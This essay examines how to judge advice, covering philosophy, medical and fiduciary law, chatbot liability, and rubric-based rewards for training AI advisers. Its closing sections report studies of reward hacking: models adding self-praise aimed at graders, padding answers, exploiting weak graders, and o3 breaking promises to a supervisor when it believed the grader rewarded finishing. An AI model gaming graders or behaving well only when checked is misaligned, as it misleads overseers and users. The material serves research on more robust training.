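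The last idea is especially useful to an adviser, because advice can change what the person will do. A friend might say, "Agree only if you can write the comments tonight." With the values above, agreeing is worth 10 times the chance that she writes, so it is better than declining if that chance is over 60%. The adherence-aware model makes the same kind of calculation over many steps. An honest friend can also tell her, as possibilists believe, that the best course is to agree and write, and that she should decline if she won't write. The adviser has to choose between telling the truth and getting a good result only when advising someone like Feldman's contrary child.

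### Advice as an invitation to trust

So far, good advice has meant recommending the right action. Some philosophers focus more on what advisers and the people they advise do together. On their accounts, advice could succeed as advice even when the person decides against it.

Edward Hinchman's *Advising as Inviting to Trust* (2005) contrasts giving someone a reason to act with influencing them by means such as threats or flattery. An adviser invites someone to trust the adviser's judgment of what is good for them, and the act of advising is complete when they reasonably do. For the trust to be reasonable, they need some evidence that the adviser isn't acting purely out of self-interest, and they must not have good evidence that the adviser is untrustworthy, or have missed such evidence through carelessness.

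Caring about someone isn't enough to make an adviser trustworthy. Hinchman mentions parents who care enormously about their grown-up children but can't judge what is good for them. Advice can even reflect badly on the person giving it, as when a near-stranger's suggestions presume intimate knowledge of someone's daily life.

Eric Wiland places advice closer to instructions, with an authority that comes from knowing what is good for the other person. Wiland also argues that when someone follows advice, they and the adviser can sometimes be acting together. *Thinking Together*, a draft paper by Habgood-Coote, reports both points in a survey of these views and proposes a third account. On that account, an adviser treats another person's problem as if it were shared, thinks it through with them, and leaves the decision to them.

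In one of Habgood-Coote's examples, Tariq asks Hannah how to train for a marathon. She writes him a plan, which is advice. When she starts phoning him early in the morning to make sure he gets up, she goes beyond advice and makes his project partly hers. The calls may well improve his race time, so a reward based on race times would favour calling him even if he wanted to be left alone.

Advising can also consist entirely of questions. Answering them may help someone choosing between two jobs realize that their objection to the first is the commute, and then decide for themselves. If advising is thinking together, the conversation has succeeded once the person understands their choice better, whatever they choose and however it works out.

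These accounts explain why pressure and flattery are poor ways to advise even when they work, but they are less helpful for telling good advice from bad. Two people can think through a medical decision together, with complete trust and goodwill, and both be wrong about how the disease progresses. Hinchman's condition that there be no evidence that the adviser is untrustworthy covers some of these cases, but the most natural evidence that an adviser is incompetent is that their earlier advice turned out badly.

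### Do results come back in the aggregate?

This leads to a serious objection to judging advice without its results. Suppose drug A gives John a fatal reaction that nobody could have foreseen. Jill still chose correctly, because A has an expected value of 8 and the others −495. But those figures are averages of possible results. If doctors faced 1,000 separate choices like hers and picked B or C every time, about 500 patients would die. So the decision seems to be good because of the results across all 1,000 patients, even though the result for any one of them doesn't affect its quality.

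Even virtues that seem to be purely about method depend partly on past results. Imagine an astrologer who listens carefully, explains each step, admits uncertainty, has nothing to gain and leaves the decision to the client. The positions of the planets still don't predict how people's lives will go. Someone who thinks advice can be good whatever its result can say that the astrologer's fault is having no good evidence, however the advice turns out. But a sign counts as good evidence about health or careers largely because it has been right often enough before.

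A harder case for the objection is the heart drugs encainide and flecainide, which doctors prescribed until a trial found that they raised the death rate. If the earlier evidence was good enough to justify prescribing them, which is debatable, the doctors had advised their patients well, though the same advice would have been indefensible after the trial. So even the average result of past advice doesn't settle whether it was good, but learning that result does change which advice is good from then on.

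Honesty resists the objection in a different way. Suppose exaggerating the danger of a cough gets more people to see a doctor and improves their health on average, even after counting the worry it causes. Many people would still think the adviser had wronged those who were misled. Someone who cares only about results can answer that lies destroy trust and do more harm in the long run. That may well be true, but it makes the case for honesty depend on a prediction about the effects of lying, whereas on Hinchman's account honesty is part of giving advice.

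I think the objection succeeds against full independence but leaves a good deal standing.

A single piece of advice can be good even if the result is bad, and some of an adviser's duties don't depend on results. But people learn which signs to trust, which questions to ask and which risks to accept mostly from how similar cases turned out.

Judging advice by its average result in similar cases requires deciding which cases are similar. Advice to see a doctor about a five-week cough can be grouped with all advice about coughs, with advice to smokers who have long-lasting coughs, or in many other ways, and each group has its own average. An average over too broad a group hides the people whom the advice harms, while too narrow a group contains too few cases to learn from. For a decision like whether to leave a marriage or emigrate, there may be no group of people similar enough for an average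 to mean much. An adviser's record can then show only how well they handle the parts of the problem that recur, such as estimating the cost of a move or noticing that the person has left something out.

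## How do law and the professions judge advice that turned out badly?

Courts usually look at advice only after something has gone wrong, which is when people find it hardest to judge a decision fairly. Negligence law deals with this by separating the questions. The person suing has to show that the adviser owed them a duty, fell below the standard of care (the level of care and skill the law expects), and caused them harm by doing so. The court isn't supposed to consider the result when deciding whether the adviser was careless, but it does consider the result when deciding whether to award money.

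### What other doctors would have done

In the 1950s John Bolam broke his hips during electroconvulsive therapy at a London hospital. The staff hadn't given him a relaxant drug, held him down or warned him of the risk, and doctors at the time disagreed about whether they should have. The judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, and the jury found for the hospital.

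The Bolam test asks whether a responsible body of an adviser's peers would accept what the adviser did. That body can be a minority, and a judge can't reject its view just because other experts seem more persuasive. Two doctors can therefore give a patient opposite advice and both meet the standard. The test doesn't check whether the accepted practice works, so if a whole profession gave the same useless advice, every member would still pass the test.

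In 1997 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that a doctor with expert support can still be liable if the judge isn't satisfied that the supporting opinion is "reasonable or responsible", according to the passage quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*. The opinion must have a logical basis, and the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits. The judges expected to overrule experts on this ground very rarely. Timms Law's *Clinical Negligence* reports that they found the opinion supporting the doctor in this case logical, so they didn't overrule it.

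Courts have applied the condition since. A general practitioner examined a Mr Marriott at home after a head injury and didn't send him back to hospital. Marriott turned out to have bleeding inside his skull, which left him severely disabled. CMS's *Expert witness* reports that when the doctor appealed in 1998, the court held that the judge had to check whether the opinion in the doctor's favour had a logical basis.

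A logical argument can still start from a false belief. Doctors who prescribed the heart drugs encainide and flecainide before a trial revealed the extra deaths would probably have satisfied both the Bolam and Bolitho tests.

### Which risks does this patient need to know about?

Nadine Montgomery, who was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, was expecting a large baby in 1999. For diabetic mothers, the chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth was 9–10%. Her obstetrician didn't mention this, although Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. The obstetrician thought the risk of serious injury to the baby was very small, and that women told about the problem would ask for a caesarean section, which she believed was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck. He went without enough oxygen for up to 12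 minutes and has cerebral palsy.

The Scottish courts applied the Bolam test and found for the hospital, because some experts would also have kept quiet. On appeal, the UK Supreme Court replaced the test for what doctors must tell patients, in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Doctors must now take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this patient would.

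The judges argued that it takes medical skill to know how dangerous an operation is, but not to decide which dangers are worth running. Doctors may differ in how much they tell patients because some respect patients more, rather than because of medical science, so accepted practice can't settle what a patient should hear. The percentage chance of harm can't settle it either, because the same harm can be worse for one patient than for another. In an Australian case that the court followed, the risk was blindness in one eye, and the patient was already blind in the other.

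The UK Supreme Court said that doctors must discuss risks in a way the patient can follow, and that "bombarding the patient with technical information" or collecting a signature doesn't meet this duty. Patients can say they don't want to know. Doctors can also withhold the information in an emergency, or when the information itself would seriously harm the patient's health, but not because they fear the patient will choose badly.

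The Montgomery standard covers what the patient hears, so a doctor can meet it while recommending a poor treatment. Doctors also still choose which treatments to discuss. Neil McCulloch, aged 39, died of a heart condition the day after leaving hospital. His family argued that the cardiologist should have told him about anti-inflammatory drugs, which some doctors would have prescribed. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that the Bolam test determines which alternatives are reasonable. The court gave the example of a diagnosis with ten possible treatments, each with some responsible medical support. If the doctor considers only four reasonable, and a responsible body of opinion agrees, the doctor need not mention the other six.

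The family's lawyers said that this undermined the patient's right to choose. The court replied that the alternative would make doctors describe treatments they thought unsuitable and could overwhelm patients with information. Both points are reasonable. A patient who would have preferred the fifth treatment may never learn that it exists, even if the doctor is candid about the other four.

### A custom that fell short

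Barbara Helling had been seeing two eye specialists in Washington State for years about her contact lenses when one of them first measured the pressure in her eyes. She was 32, had glaucoma and had lost most of her field of vision. When she sued, experts for both sides agreed that the profession didn't routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease.

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington found the specialists negligent anyway, without sending the question to a jury. It reasoned that the test was cheap, harmless and reliable, and that the damage was permanent. The court quoted a 1932 decision about a tugboat called the T.J. Hooper, in which Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

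The ruling fills the gap in Bolam, since a profession can no longer defend a bad practice by showing that it is common. But the court considered the one patient who had the disease and said little about the other 24,999. If the test gave a false positive in 2% of healthy people, an invented figure, about 500 of them would be sent for further tests for each case found. Routine testing might still have been worthwhile, because raised eye pressure is generally detectable for five to ten years before it does permanent damage. The court did not weigh that benefit against the false positives, though, and judges who have just read about a young woman's blindness are in a poor position to do so.

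Justice Utter agreed with the result but was uncomfortable calling the doctors careless when they had taken all the usual precautions. He thought the decision came close to strict liability, in which someone pays for harm without being at fault. On that view, the court was deciding who should bear the loss, and the specialists' advice may not have been bad.

### Loyalty, care and hindsight

Some advisers, such as trustees, company directors and investment advisers, are fiduciaries, meaning that the law requires them to act for someone else's benefit. Their duty of care concerns how well they investigate and decide. Their duty of loyalty concerns whose interests they serve, so they can be liable even for careful, well-informed advice if they gave it to enrich themselves.

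Investment law needs an explicit rule about luck because even careful investors lose money when markets fall. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act (1994), a model law that most US states have adopted, requires courts to judge a trustee by the circumstances at the time of the decision "and not by hindsight", and to consider the whole portfolio instead of each investment separately. A trustee who spread a family's savings widely and lost a fifth of them in a crash may have done nothing wrong. Putting everything into one company's shares without good reason would be imprudent even if the shares doubled, although the family would then have no loss to sue over.

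The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the US statute on workplace pensions, similarly requires those who manage pension investments to act with the care, skill and diligence of a prudent person familiar with such matters. Courts mostly examine what the managers investigated and how they reached their decision. But in *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that managers must also keep monitoring their investments and remove imprudent ones. A manager may therefore be careless in ignoring ten years of poor returns, even though those returns don't prove that the original choice was careless.

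Brokers have a narrower duty. Under Regulation Best Interest, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has enforced since 2020, a broker making a recommendation to a retail customer must act in the customer's best interest and not put the broker's own interests first. The broker must disclose important facts, take reasonable care and deal with conflicts of interest. The duty again applies at the moment of the recommendation and generally ends there unless the broker has agreed to monitor the account, so the broker need not find out how the advice worked.

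### Directors who got a good price

Company directors have the most protection. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in what they honestly believed was the company's interest. If the presumption holds, the court won't ask whether the decision was wise. The best-known case in which directors lost this protection involved an offer to buy the company for well above its market price.

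In September 1980 Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of Trans Union, proposed selling the company for $55 a share when the market price was about $38. He had chosen the price himself after checking whether a buyer could repay the loans used to buy the company from its earnings, but he hadn't worked out what the company was worth. He gave the board a 20-minute talk, and the directors had no written summary or valuation. The finance chief told them that $55 was at the low end of the fair range. They approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

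The majority opinion in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*, held the directors grossly negligent in approving the sale of their company. The directors argued that the premium of about 45% over the market price showed the price was fair. The court answered that the directors themselves believed the market undervalued the company, so the premium was weak evidence of a fair price. The directors also pointed to the four months after they approved the sale in September, when the company could look for better bids and none went through. The court rejected this "post hoc approach" and judged the decision by the information reasonably available when they made it. Shareholders had voted nearly 70% of the shares in favour of the sale, but the court found that the directors hadn't told them all the important facts.

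The damages still depended on the result, because the directors owed money only to the extent that the shares had been worth more than $55. If a proper valuation had been $50, the shareholders would have recovered nothing, even though the process would have been just as careless.

### What would the client have done?

To find that bad advice caused harm, a court has to decide what would have happened with good advice. Statisticians can estimate this only as an average over many people, but a judge has to decide it for one person, usually from testimony given after the outcome is known. The usual standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not.

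In Montgomery's case, the lower courts had decided that a warning wouldn't have changed her mind, after asking how she would have reacted to the tiny risk of grave injury to the baby. The UK Supreme Court said they should have asked about the 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. The best evidence that the obstetrician's silence had caused the injury was her own testimony that she hadn't mentioned this risk because Montgomery would "no doubt" have requested a caesarean.

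Other patients have lost at this stage. A Mrs Duce developed severe chronic pain after a hysterectomy and said her doctors hadn't warned her properly. As the UK Supreme Court recounts in McCulloch, she lost partly because she had been so determined to have the operation that a warning wouldn't have stopped her. In a 1989 case described by the Law Gazette, doctors failed to offer a pregnant woman a test for abnormalities. She lost because the judge found she would have followed her consultant's advice not to have it. In both cases, the courts in effect gave the missing advice no value because it wouldn't have changed what the patient did.

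In *Chester v. Afshar* (2004), a House of Lords case, a surgeon failed to warn a patient that a back operation carried a 1–2% risk of paralysis, and the paralysis occurred. The trial judge did not find that a warning would have made her refuse the operation permanently. She might have had it later, at the same risk.

This is a hard case because the patient would very probably have escaped injury if she had been warned, since an operation on another day had a 98–99% chance of going well, yet the missing warning may not have made paralysis more likely. If she would have had the operation later anyway, a thousand patients like her would suffer as many injuries with the warning as without it. Hughes explains in *Crossman v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust* that the Lords found for the patient by three votes to two, modifying the usual rules of causation to vindicate her right to choose. On that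 reasoning, the warning was worth something to her even if it wouldn't have lowered her risk.

In the United States, a client who sues a lawyer for missing a deadline generally has to prove that they would have won the original case, so the second court has to try a "case within a case". Suppose the lost claim was for $100,000 and had a 40% chance of success. The client would get nothing, because the claim was more likely to fail than succeed. English courts can instead award damages for the lost chance, which here would be $40,000, the claim's expected value. This is much closer to how an AI trainer would want to score the lawyer's mistake.

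Lawsuits are also a poor record of who gives good advice, because they require harm and so leave out careless advisers whose clients were lucky. Professional regulators can fill some of this gap. The SEC can penalise a broker, and a medical regulator can discipline a doctor, without proving that the client or patient ended up worse off.

### Do these standards improve advice?

Critics often complain that liability leads professionals to protect themselves instead of their clients. They may order needless tests, recite every conceivable risk or avoid reasonable gambles. In Montgomery, the judges considered the argument that their ruling would encourage defensive practice and lawsuits. They replied that patients who understand the risks and make the choice themselves may be less likely to sue, that official guidance to doctors had long required much the same, and that other countries had managed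 under similar rules. They accepted that court outcomes would become less predictable, but thought the benefits justified this. Their predictions are reasonable, but the judgment includes no data to support them.

Some evidence comes from company boards. Grinstein and Rossi (2014), in *Good Monitoring, Bad Monitoring*, compared share prices of firms incorporated in Delaware, where the Van Gorkom ruling applied, with those of similar firms elsewhere. Over ten days, Delaware firms in fast-growing industries lost 2.1% relative to the others, while those in slow-growing industries gained 1.4%. The slow-growing firms then cut back on investment and acquisitions. Grinstein and Rossi conclude that the ruling made boards more cautious, which helped firms that had been spending too freely and hurt firms with good opportunities. Share prices reflect what investors expected, so they are indirect evidence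 of what boards decided.

Delaware's legislature soon let companies adopt clauses that shield directors from paying damages for carelessness, and these clauses are now standard. According to Open Casebook, a Delaware court would probably not hold directors liable on the same facts today.

Another worry is box-ticking. A board can commission a valuation, hold three meetings and keep excellent minutes without seriously considering saying no. A hospital can have a signed consent form from a patient who understood none of it. Courts have tried to prevent this by asking whether directors really informed themselves and whether the patient could follow the explanation, but documents are easier to check than understanding. Anyone who wants to turn these standards into scores faces the same difficulty.

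The hardest complaint to answer is that professional custom lags behind the evidence. Bolitho lets judges reject a profession's custom only in rare cases, and Helling shows that when they do, they may be reasoning from a single unlucky patient. Judges are better placed to notice that a profession has ignored good evidence than to produce that evidence themselves.

### Who answers for advice from an AI system?

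An AI system can't lose a licence or pay damages, so the legal question is what the company behind it owes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whose chatbot had given him wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal applied ordinary negligence law, finding that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that the customer had relied on what it told him. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

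US families have also used product liability law, which concerns defects in a product's design. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used a companion chatbot heavily. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed, including those that the app's design was defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had caused the death. The European Union's revised product liability directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

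This approach suits chatbots in that a court can examine a design that affected millions of conversations, whereas a malpractice case focuses on what one adviser told one client. The family still has to prove causation by showing that a safer design would have changed what happened.

Legislatures have mostly restricted what AI systems may do or claim to be, and a chatbot could comply with such rules and still give bad advice. In August 2025 Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional, and barred therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions on its own. Since January 2026 California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to disclose that the chatbot is an AI where users might otherwise mistake it for a human. Another California law prohibits AI systems from implying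 that they are licensed health professionals.

Whether a duty of loyalty applies depends on who provides the service. A registered investment adviser owes its clients loyalty and care even if software produces the recommendations. The Illinois and California laws don't impose a general duty of loyalty on chatbot companies. In 2023 the SEC proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in the predictive technology they use with investors, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

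A 2025 Utah law covers one part of loyalty. Companies that run mental-health chatbots must label advertisements in the conversation and may not use what people type to target most advertising at them. A company could obey these advertising rules and still train its chatbot to keep people talking for longer than is good for them.

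## Can standards of good process serve as a training reward?

Courts and regulators judge advisers largely by how they reached and gave their advice. A trainer could similarly score each of a chatbot's replies on, for instance, whether it asked how long a cough had lasted or listed the signs of an emergency. The trainer wouldn't have to wait to see how the advice turned out, and luck wouldn't affect the reward. But the criteria have to pick out advice that helps people, even after training has pushed the model to meet as many of them as it can.

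### Supervising process instead of outcomes

*The spectrum* (2022), an essay by the AI research organisation Ought, argues for training AI systems by rewarding good process. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its plan, not because they had watched earlier copies succeed. An AI that helps someone decide whether to take iron supplements could likewise be judged on how it clarifies the question, searches for studies and discards the weak ones.

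Ought compares two ways to train a business adviser. One is to train it on later returns, which reinforces whatever looks good in hindsight. The other is to train it to imitate decisions that a well-equipped human supervisor considers good beforehand. The second approach works even when results take decades, and it gives the AI no outcome measure to game. Ought concedes that developers can almost always improve a system on any single metric by training the whole system on that metric, so they will be tempted to go back to outcomes. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes that the idea is now also called MONA, the method that rewards each step according to an overseer's forecast.

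The early evidence came from mathematics, where people can mark each step of a solution as right or wrong and a reward model can learn to predict those marks. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that such a model was much more reliable than one trained only on final answers, but adds that nobody knew how far this would carry over to other fields. There is good reason to doubt that it carries over to advice, because a proof's conclusion is true if every step is valid, whereas an adviser can do everything properly and still be wrong about the person.

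### From a checklist to a number

Few kinds of advice have steps that are simply right or wrong, so trainers use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well chatbots handle health conversations. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians across 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, about ten for each.

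A criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model decides whether the reply meets it. The score is:

score = points for the criteria met / sum of all the positive points

A negative score counts as 0. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, show how their company's medical chatbot fared when a clinician asked about a patient with haemophilia, whose joint kept bleeding and whose blood pressure was falling:

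| Criterion | Worth | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first sentence or two | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids to support blood pressure | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Gives specific doses of the missing clotting factor | +8 | No | 0 |

The reply earned −3 of a possible 25 points, so it scored 0. If it had opened with "Call the rapid response team now", it would have earned 17 points and scored 0.68. That difference seems right for an emergency, but it also shows how much a model can gain from one well-placed sentence.

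*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians and found that in 22.5% of cases they disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion. The automatic grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Its macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, was 0.709 out of 1.

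*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, found similar agreement between two physicians, 75.6% on 911 items. The same grader does well on clear cases. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* found that it matched two physicians' final verdict 95.9% of the time on a set of 197 items where they almost always agreed.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Writing fuller test conversations might therefore reduce disagreement. For training, though, the amount of disagreement matters less than whether the grader's errors follow a pattern, because a model can learn to exploit consistent errors, while random ones tend to cancel out over thousands of replies.

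### Training on rubrics

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train a small model on about 20,000 medical questions. A larger model wrote each rubric using a reference answer. One question was how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. Its rubric awarded 5 points for the right formula, 5 for recommending a safe first dose and 4 for explaining why the doctor shouldn't give the full calculated amount at once.

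The trainer can add up the weights of the criteria met and divide by the total, or show the whole rubric to the grader and ask for one overall mark. The overall mark worked slightly better. Gunjal and colleagues also trained models on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
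| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Rubrics clearly beat a single overall score, and a model given a good answer to work from could write them about as well as physicians. But GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the tests, so some of the improvement may be skill at satisfying GPT-4o-mini. On a multiple-choice science test, which has known answers, the relative gain over training without rubrics was smaller, at up to 7%. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining rubrics for open questions with automatic checks for closed ones did better than using either alone.

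All of these scores come from reading text. None of them shows whether a reader can tell good medical decisions from bad ones.

### Two clinics in Kano

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Between January and May 2025, community health workers with a three-year diploma examined 660 patients and wrote a plan for each that covered diagnoses, tests and drugs. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it.

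Neither plan affected the patient's care. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient independently, treated them, and then rated both plans without knowing which was the revised one. An error in the records system fixed the order of the plans in the first weeks, so the ratings cover only later visits, about 450 in most analyses. The researchers also offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia. Three academic physicians reviewed the notes of 59 patients, with two reviewers for each patient.

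The health workers liked the feedback. They changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, diagnoses for 41% and tests for 33%, and they said the AI had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The academic reviewers also preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little difference:

| Change after AI feedback, in percentage points | Academic reviewers, 59 patients | On-site physicians, same 59 | On-site physicians, all rated patients |
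|---|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 | −3.6 | −0.9 |
| Plans risking short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 | −1.8 |
| Plans risking long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 | −0.9 |

The differences the on-site physicians found could all be due to chance, but none of those the academic reviewers found could be. The on-site physicians saw no clear improvement even though they found errors in 64% of the original plans. By their assessment, revised plans left out a needed drug slightly less often, down 2.5 percentage points from 38%, but the number of tests they considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

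The laboratory results were mixed too. After feedback, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. They added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and each group found one case. In the wider screening, about 11% of patients had anaemia, so the feedback was poor at identifying which patients to test for it. The feedback also didn't detectably improve how well treatments matched patients' diseases.

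The AI had advised confirming malaria with a test before treating it. Through a misunderstanding, the health worker deleted the one positive malaria test and kept the drug.

### What a reader of notes cannot see

A reviewer can check whether the parts of a record are consistent, but not whether the record leaves something out. If a health worker never asks about fever, a plan without a malaria test may look sensible. An AI that reads the same note also lacks this information, so it can make the plan more consistent with the note without improving it for the patient.

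That explains only part of the disagreement in Kano. The academic reviewers also had the on-site physician's note and all the test results. Abaluck and colleagues then gave the AI the physician's record of the patient's symptoms instead of the health worker's. Its suggestions about tests moved closer to the physician's choices, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from them.

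A manual review traced much of the gap to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI feedback changed these patients' treatment plans, and the academic reviewers expected more benefit from the changes than the on-site physicians did. The academics had more training and may have been right about the long-term risk. The on-site physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to keep up treatment, which even a perfect record of the prescription would not show.

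Nobody received the health workers' plans, so the study can't show which group judged better. The on-site physicians were judging process too, but with more information. Their estimate for the 59 patients is also imprecise, as the 95% interval for the change in any error runs from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 6. The researchers picked those patients because an on-site physician had rated the original plan very harmful or had seen a large change after the feedback.

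The estimate for all rated patients is more certain and makes a drop of more than about 4 points unlikely. Rewards from the academic reviewers would have strongly reinforced the AI's feedback, while rewards from the on-site physicians would have barely reinforced it. In the Penda trial in Kenya, notes improved without a detectable gain in health, which is another reason to be careful with rewards based on notes.

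### How a model games a checklist

In Kano, the AI hadn't trained on the reviewers' ratings. Once a score becomes the reward, a model can also learn what its grader overlooks.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit and asked three leading models whether the credit was deserved. On medical questions with the weak grader, the share of these new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Often the criterion had two requirements and the grader had given credit for meeting only one. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

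A good grader doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. Using the rubric, the three leading models preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger grader to those of the untrained model on 85.8% of medical questions, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

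The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain. Facts and warnings that belong in a reply are easy to list, but nobody can list every possible error. A model can therefore gain by adding more relevant-sounding material, and loses little if some of it is false. The judges were all language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues say their analysis doesn't prove that the rubrics' weighting is the cause.

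Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, found the same gap by planting errors in medical answers. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the errors and judged that about 80% could change a diagnosis or treatment. Yet on three tests, the rubric score most often stayed the same. On HealthBench, counting ties as half, the rubric ranked the original above the altered answer only 59.9% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Wrong doses were among the errors that rubrics caught least often, although the clinicians agreed that they mattered.

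Some models generate answers that include claims about their own quality, addressed to the grader. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes training in which answers included claims that they were correct or met the rubric. When a grader was instructed not to give credit for such claims alone, the average score of the flagged answers fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created this weakness on purpose by adding a bonus for answers that contained self-praise. Their small model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after ordinary rubric training. With the bonus, it scored 36.1, lower than before training. In two of their eight experiments with different flaws, the model never learned to exploit the flaw.

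### Learning to please the grader

A model could go further and learn to work out what its grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested for this in July 2026 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run.

They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set said the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task:

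| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it if it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents also reversed the leadership's preference, so a model that followed its developers would have shown the opposite pattern. In other coding tests, the grader's preferences also had more effect on later versions, even on matters as trivial as the type of loop to use, while other parties' preferences gained little or no influence. Training another model to cheat on tests made it more than twice as sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted.

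The o3 run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, and none of the tasks involved giving advice. Still, the result suggests a risk in relying on process standards. Suppose a chatbot tells people when to see a doctor only because it expects a grader to check. It will score as well as a chatbot that does so for the right reason, so training on that score can't separate the two. But it might stop giving that advice when it believes that nobody will grade the conversation.

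### Repairing the rubric and the grader

Several remedies make gaming harder. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model can't rely on the same criteria every time. This improved scores from a separate grader by up to 3% on difficult HealthBench conversations and 7% on research questions. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for finding and repairing rubric defects before training starts.

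Adding penalties for mistakes may not help when rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. Gunjal and colleagues got the same score, 37.2%, with and without penalties. They suspect that the model writing the rubrics was bad at predicting which mistakes would matter.

A trainer can also stop training early. With the weak grader, Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model did best on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its reward kept rising. They found a warning sign that needs no outside judge, based on the probabilities the model assigns to good rubric-following answers with and without the rubric in view. In all their runs, the gap between these probabilities stopped shrinking at about the time real improvement stopped.

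A grader that can look up facts can catch errors that a rubric misses. Farrow and colleagues took 380 pairs of answers that the rubric had scored equally, each consisting of an original and a version with a planted error, and had a model check each claim against search results. The model flagged the planted error in about 78% of the pairs. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, but some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified the originals. A reward based on this check might teach a model to say only things that are easy to look up.

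Search can reveal that a dose is too high for anyone, but not that this person smokes or has stopped taking their tablets. To learn that, someone has to talk to the person independently, as the physicians in Kano did. This is too expensive to do for every conversation, but a few hundred such checks could show whether someone who knows the facts also prefers the replies that the cheap grader rates highest.

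### Correcting the rubric with results

Even a grader who knows the person can be wrong about which advice helps. A trainer could use results to learn which advice helps and set the rubric's weights accordingly, instead of rewarding the result of each conversation. None of these rubric experiments did this, but randomisation makes it possible.

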